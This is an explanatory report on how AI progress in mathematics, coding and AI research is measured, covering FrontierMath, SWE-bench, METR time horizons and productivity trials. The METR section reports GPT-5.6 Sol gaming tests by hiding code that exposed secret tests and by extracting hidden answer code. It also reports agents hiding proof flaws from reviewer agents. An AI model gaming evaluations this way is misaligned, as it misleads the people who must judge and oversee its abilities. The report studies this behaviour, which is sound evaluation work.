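Less famous problems provide a larger sample for testing models. In May 2026 Epoch AI gathered about 500 mathematicians and theoretical physicists in five cities to write open problems for FrontierMath. The proposers and referees graded each problem's importance before any model tried it. The reported results are as of the autumn.

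| Importance | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Total | 49 | 10 | 20% |

AI alone solved five of the ten, and people working with AI solved the other five. The top two grades have too few problems for their percentages to be reliable, but a problem's importance evidently doesn't reliably predict how hard it will be for AI. The overall rate depends heavily on the collection. By September, two specialised systems had resolved 13 of the roughly 700 listed open problems from Paul Erdős's work, or about 2%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

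Success rates are much higher on First Proof, whose problems have unpublished solutions. One assessment credits Gemini with six of the original ten, in line with the best score in the second batch. With so few problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The batches are small because experts have to spend a lot of time checking every proof.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers addressing 372 open problems, the largest release of results and the hardest to interpret. The papers range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong, according to He, and the company had not translated all of them into Lean. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the models tried.

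### What experts contribute

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a scaffold for working alongside experts. A coordinating agent sets goals with the user and assigns them to parallel workstreams, where other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Reviewer agents must approve each report before the system marks it as complete.

Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) report that their system, AI co-mathematician, can also work alone. In May 2026 it solved 23 of 48 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, or 48%, against 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, and failed on two that others had solved. It had up to 48 hours per problem and, unlike in the usual test, no token limit, so extra computing may explain much of the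 gain. The test was also run before Epoch AI corrected the answer key in June.

Its work with the mathematician Marc Lackenby shows more clearly what a person adds. Lackenby asked it whether every finite group has a presentation in which deleting any one of the relations makes the group infinite. A presentation describes a group by generators and the relations they obey. For example, a group with one generator a and the relation a³ = 1 has three elements, and deleting the relation makes it infinite. If the redundant relation a⁶ = 1 is added, deleting that one leaves the group finite.

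The system set up one workstream to prove the statement and another to disprove it. A reviewer agent found a gap in the first attempted proof. Lackenby read the rejected draft, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and realized from the reviewer's criticism how to fill the gap. The system then wrote out a complete proof that the statement is true. The draft would have failed automatic scoring although it contained most of the solution, and someone without Lackenby's knowledge of the field might well have discarded it.

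Other users had smaller gains. Semon Rezchikov obtained a key lemma for a problem about Hamiltonian systems, and with another idea he reached a dead end quickly instead of after perhaps a week. Some mathematicians found the tool less effective for their work. Zheng and colleagues describe two ways it fails. Sometimes the agents revise a flawed argument until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw, as in the cognitive wells that Dang and colleagues found in olympiad proofs. At other times the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round of revision.

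Experts also usually choose the questions. According to He, nearly all the striking results of summer 2026 began with serious mathematicians who knew what to ask and could recognize an answer. In May, GPT-5.4 refuted a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem did not normally use, and the mathematician Will Sawin then found a better proof. There are exceptions to this reliance on experts, such as an amateur with school-level mathematics who got a correct proof of another Erdős problem from a model.

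### Proof without understanding

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no person understands the proof or can take responsibility for it. It accuses AI companies of valuing technical validity over clarity and accountability, and calls for democratic oversight of these companies. The association also said that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. There is little reason for that doubt now that so many independent checkers have accepted the proof.

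The complaint about understanding is much stronger. Alpöge released the proof before mastering large parts of the mathematics in it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of models from three companies, but so far it only reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it fully proves. Mathematicians value a proof partly for methods they can use elsewhere, and most of these methods are still available only as code. That may change quickly, given how much shorter the proof became in five days.

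AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that formal verification alone does not satisfy the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance.

Less famous results have too few readers. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system can produce a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it. Lean can check correctness, but people still have to judge whether a result is interesting and absorb its ideas. Terence Tao, long one of the most influential supporters of AI in mathematics, has responded to the flood of results with "We have to slow down", a line that He now shows in talks.

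STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, adopted experimental rules for 2027 to test whether authors understand their papers, because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. According to the program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in recent years.

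Hiring is under similar pressure. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones. The committees would also test how well the candidate understands the works.

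## Coding contests, repository tests and task length

A computer can run a program and check what it does, so tests of coding need far fewer expert graders than tests of mathematical proof. Coding tests differ mainly in how large and how tidy the work is. A contest problem is a self-contained puzzle that a strong student might solve in an hour. In a repository test, the model must repair real software that other people wrote. A long agent task might involve building a working tool or training a model, and can take a professional a day or more.

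### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. Contestants write programs, which a judging system runs on hidden test cases, and a program that handles only the small cases earns partial credit. In 2024 OpenAI's entry ranked about halfway down the field. In 2025 its system scored 533 out of 600 points in an online track for AI, and only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher.

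The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives each team of three university students one computer and five hours, and awards no partial credit. At the 2025 world finals, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, while the best student team solved 11. GPT-5 produced 11 of OpenAI's solutions, and an unreleased model the other. The best models therefore saturated the ICPC a year before they saturated the IMO.

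The Japanese site AtCoder also runs heuristic contests, which pose optimization problems with no known perfect answer, such as moving many robots across a crowded grid in as few steps as possible. Better solutions earn more points. In July 2025 the programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a ten-hour final in Tokyo, and OpenAI's entry came second. Five months later, an agent from the company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder contest against about 800 people. Because these contests have no known best score, they can still be used to compare models after the ICPC no longer separates them.

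Contest problems are well suited to training models on checkable answers because each has an exact specification and thorough tests, and thousands of old ones are online with solutions. But they don't test whether a model can navigate a large program that somebody else wrote.

### Repairs to real software

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change to the code. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group failed before the original repair and should now pass. The second group passed before the repair and should still pass, to check that the change has not broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers select 500 tasks they considered fair, which became SWE-bench Verified.

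The best score on it rose from about 64% in April 2025 to 75% in August, according to a comment by Aaron Staley on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. By the end of that year, the best score was about 81%.

Flawed tests accounted for part of the remaining gap. Suppose a bug report says that a function for averaging numbers crashes on an empty list. One programmer might make it return 0, and another might make it return a clear error message. If the hidden test requires 0 because the original repair returned 0, the second programmer fails, although the report never mentioned 0. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that, of 138 audited tasks that its models often failed, at least 59% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions, or about 82 of the full 500 tasks. If those tests rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so a model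 at 81% was already close to the maximum.

OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory, which fits the overlap that Bengio and colleagues had reported in 2025. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to track progress and recommended a successor, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. Pro's tasks are larger and come from private code or from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them. When Pro came out in September 2025, the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks, compared with more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified.

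### How METR measures task length

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how much work a model can take on, which a benchmark percentage doesn't show. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts that a model has a 50% chance of success.

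The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language. One of the hardest is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, which takes about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
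2. The model, inside a scaffold, makes six separate attempts at each task, up to a limit on time and tokens. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that succeeded by reward hacking, and METR rescores them.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

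The curve is logistic. If t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is a slope, the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b(log₂ t − log₂ h))).

When t equals h, the exponent is 0 and p is 50%. The logarithm is to base 2, so b describes the effect of doubling the task length. With b = 0.6, the chance of success is 35% for a task twice as long as the horizon and 65% for a task half as long.

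The same curve gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the task must be 1.386 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than h. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's first estimates fit this slope well, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short jobs. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that can be understood only in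 light of the earlier ones.

A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed third.

### Estimates from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

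In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed the software that runs them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that these changes raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Estimates from the two sets therefore shouldn't be combined in one series without a warning, and the table marks which set each estimate uses. The later figures for the two Claude Opus models and GPT-5.2 are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

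| Model | Released | Tasks | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 170 | 2 h 17 min | 1.1–4.7 h | 25 min |
| GPT-5, new estimate | August 2025 | 228 | 3 h 34 min | 2–8 h | not given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 170 | 2 h 42 min | 1.3–5.8 h | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 228 | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 228 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h | 66 min |
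| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 228 | 12 h | 5.3–60.6 h | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By May 2026 | 228 | At least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | not given |

METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. The table appears to show a decline only if a reader compares GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimate on the old tasks with GPT-5's estimate on the new ones.

Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR's 228 tasks could measure. The Decoder reported that only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR labels all estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

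METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months.

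The older estimates are consistent with that pace. Going from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026, when Astra came out, means about three and a half doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.7 months.

### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a time horizon for it. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to score better without solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

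The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 h | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by the equivalent of more than 16 months of progress.

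The estimates vary so widely because there are so few long tasks. If a model fails most of the longest ones, the fitted curve crosses 50% within the range of task lengths tested, but if the same attempts count as successes, it may not reach 50% until far beyond that range. The hardest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, so an estimate of 270 hours is nine times longer than any task METR had given the model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

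All three rules can skew the result, because a cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the work honestly. Counting it as a failure underestimates a model that had the ability but took a shortcut, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and would also bias the result if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it could not solve. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

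METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore not evidence that Sol was weaker than Claude Opus 4.6. METR also warned that the wording of tasks and prompts may affect how often a model cheats.

The evaluation was not fully independent. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

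Like Sol, companies' internal agents cheated in some apparently successful attempts at long tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June.

### Wide intervals and too few long tasks

Even without cheating, a single task can change the estimate for a leading model. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* notes that a developer could raise its model's score through luck or overfitting on a handful of long tasks.

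The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks, where they matter most. As of January, METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt tasks, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take that much time off from their jobs.

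METR agrees with most of this criticism. Its researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the 228 tasks nearly saturated and said it needed longer ones, which it added in November.

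Averaging only the successful human times introduces another error, because it can underestimate a task's length. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after eight, the successful times give a length of two hours. Including the third person's eight hours would raise the geometric mean to about 3.2 hours, and that person would have needed at least eight hours to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28–47%. METR points to a bias in the opposite direction. The people it hires don't know the code in advance, so they probably need longer than an expert who works with it every day.

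These errors matter less for the rate of growth. If every task took 40% longer than METR estimates, every model's horizon would rise by 40% and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. They could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, because those tasks would look too short and recent models' horizons would be underestimated. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

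The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Both versions show fast exponential growth, but a difference of a few weeks between two doubling times is not good evidence that progress has sped up.

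Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In their analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth up to early 2025 thus required less improvement than it appears to on the curve. This objection doesn't apply to the growth since then, because GPT-5 and later models all have horizons well above 30 minutes.

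### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that can mark the result, both of which much professional work lacks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but METR's later work supports the objection. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their code as a whole, and not only by whether it passed automatic tests.

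METR replies that it never meant the time horizon to cover all work. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours, and it expects horizons in different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels. This suggests that models are improving at more than software, but it doesn't establish how long a task they can handle in an ordinary office.

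The clearest difference between tasks that agents do well and tasks they do badly is how easily progress can be checked. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. The agent can test its version against the original's behaviour at every step, and by mid-2026 agents could recreate some programs that would take people weeks. In the same period, METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an opponent.

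The November update tested judgment directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

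Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's chart implies, both at 80% success. In one comparison, the chart implies 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

These ratios exaggerate the disagreement with METR's measurements. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest 80% horizon in the table above is 70 minutes, about six times OpenAI's figure, although it belongs to an older model. Naam's comparison for matching models gives smaller ratios of 33 and 41. The companies' staff may also have given models some tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But even a sixfold gap is large, and it means a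 horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how much research work a company can hand over to models.

### Is succeeding half the time enough?

According to *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a model that succeeds half the time can be very valuable if a person checks its output before anyone relies on it, because the person keeps the good results and discards the rest. If the output goes straight to a customer, the model needs to succeed roughly 95% to 99.9% of the time.

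With a slope of 0.6, the curve puts the 95% horizon at about a thirtieth of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a two-hundredth. For GPT-5, the original estimate gives horizons of less than five minutes at 95% and about 40 seconds at 99%.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and reliable human times are hard to get for those. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, since even a perfect model could not reach 99% if 2% of the short tasks had faulty tests. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar.

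Two of the Claude Opus models fit that expectation less well. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold, but the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4. The newer model may have gained mostly on long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones.

Noise is at least as likely an explanation. METR fits a separate slope for each model, and for Opus 4.6 that slope depends heavily on a few long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that giving all models the same slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two grow at the same rate. The 80% horizon, a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, is still the better starting point for deciding how much work to hand over without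 review.

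## Effects on programmers and on AI research

A model that can finish a week-long test task may save its user less than a week, because people still have to explain the task, check the result and fit it into work the model has never seen. Measuring the saving requires comparing similar work done with and without AI, which is getting harder because many programmers now refuse to work without it.

### Trials with and without AI

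*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of how AI affects programmers' productivity. METR, which ran the trial, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

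In the trial, tasks took programmers 19% longer with AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had forecast 38%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. It comes from early-2025 models, which had little room to help because the programmers knew their code well and the projects had strict standards. The gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured times matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

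Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, had found a gain from simpler tools. They combined three company trials with 4,867 programmers, some of whom received an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can also rise if people split their work into smaller tasks. Their own trial prevented this by fixing each task before random assignment.

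METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase in task time for the first group, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so both include zero.

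METR doesn't trust these estimates, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were often missing. Some programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

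Holding tasks back from a trial can lower the measured saving from AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the programmer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the trial covers seven hours of work and shows a saving of half an hour, or about 7%.

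*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data using assumptions that favour a large effect, and estimates a speed-up of 20%, compared with 6% overall in METR's results. Missing tasks could therefore hide a useful gain, but probably not a doubling of speed, at least among people willing to take part. METR thinks programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

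### A company that doubled its output

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of refusals, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging. The data cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

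Monthly pull requests per active programmer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each programmer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its old level as use accumulated. The rest of the increase occurred among all programmers at the same time and might come from better models and automated review or from something unrelated to AI, so AI's total effect lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

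Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that programmers did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which may help explain why METR found no gain in mature projects.

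Much of the added work fell to reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per programmer per month.

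The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but people undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and people were reading less of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes without visible AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the changes AI had helped write. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may account for it.

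### Why more code led to few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages of getting software to users. It combined public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with data on AI use for more than 100,000 programmers. It matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows output after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

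| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that AI sped up writing code much more than the human work that follows, such as reviewing it and preparing a release.

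Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go on writing code and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, it takes about 13 hours. The release now takes 77 hours instead of 100, so the team can produce 1.3 times as many. If AI wrote the code instantly, the release would still take 64 hours, and the team could never exceed 1.56 times its old rate. The general formula, with f for the share of the work that AI speeds up and s for how much faster that part becomes, is

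overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

The 36 hours were chosen to match the study's result, but 36 of 100 hours is a plausible share. The ceiling rises only if AI takes over some of the other 64 hours, as it did when He and colleagues' company automated much of its review, and it falls if the extra code needs more checking.

A count of releases is an imperfect measure, because a release may contain more than it used to. Figures from four app marketplaces suggest that this is not the full explanation. The number of new apps rose, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, including the software AI companies use for research.

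### What AI companies measure in their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science.

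OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, is more informative because it covers results. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

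OpenAI defines success, judges the outcomes and sells the agents it is evaluating. In the September report, an AI classifier decided whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. The company did publish its unflattering 25%, and it warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. A change in tasks alone could move the average a long way. If researchers delegated four serving-code tasks for every monitoring task, the two rates above would give an average of 36%. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 52%, even though the agents had not improved.

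OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR's volunteers badly misjudged their own speed, so the survey is better evidence of respondents' enthusiasm for the agents than of their output with them.

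Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR, an outside organisation, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

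METR tentatively judges that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). But if Claude did 26% of the work without taking any human time and didn't help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Either Claude also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead, or at least one of the estimates is off.

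Other causes can produce a similar jump. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 coincided with a jump on Epoch AI's index, long before agents did much research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of that change, but a later advance in training could have the same effect. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

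Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and that Anthropic said there that the factor might plausibly exceed 2.

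### How AI could speed up its own improvement

If AI can do AI research, better models could produce the next models sooner, and those could work faster still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and a very rapid version an intelligence explosion. But progress won't necessarily accelerate, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Economists compare these two effects using a number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research labour force. With r = 1.5, doubling the total research makes the labour force 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much research but takes only 2 ÷ 2.8, or about 71%, of the time, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.7, the labour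 force grows only 1.6-fold, the next doubling takes 23% longer, and progress slows down.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, all above the threshold of 1. The data are limited, though, and the calculation assumes full automation and no other shortages, such as of computing power, time for experiments or research judgment.

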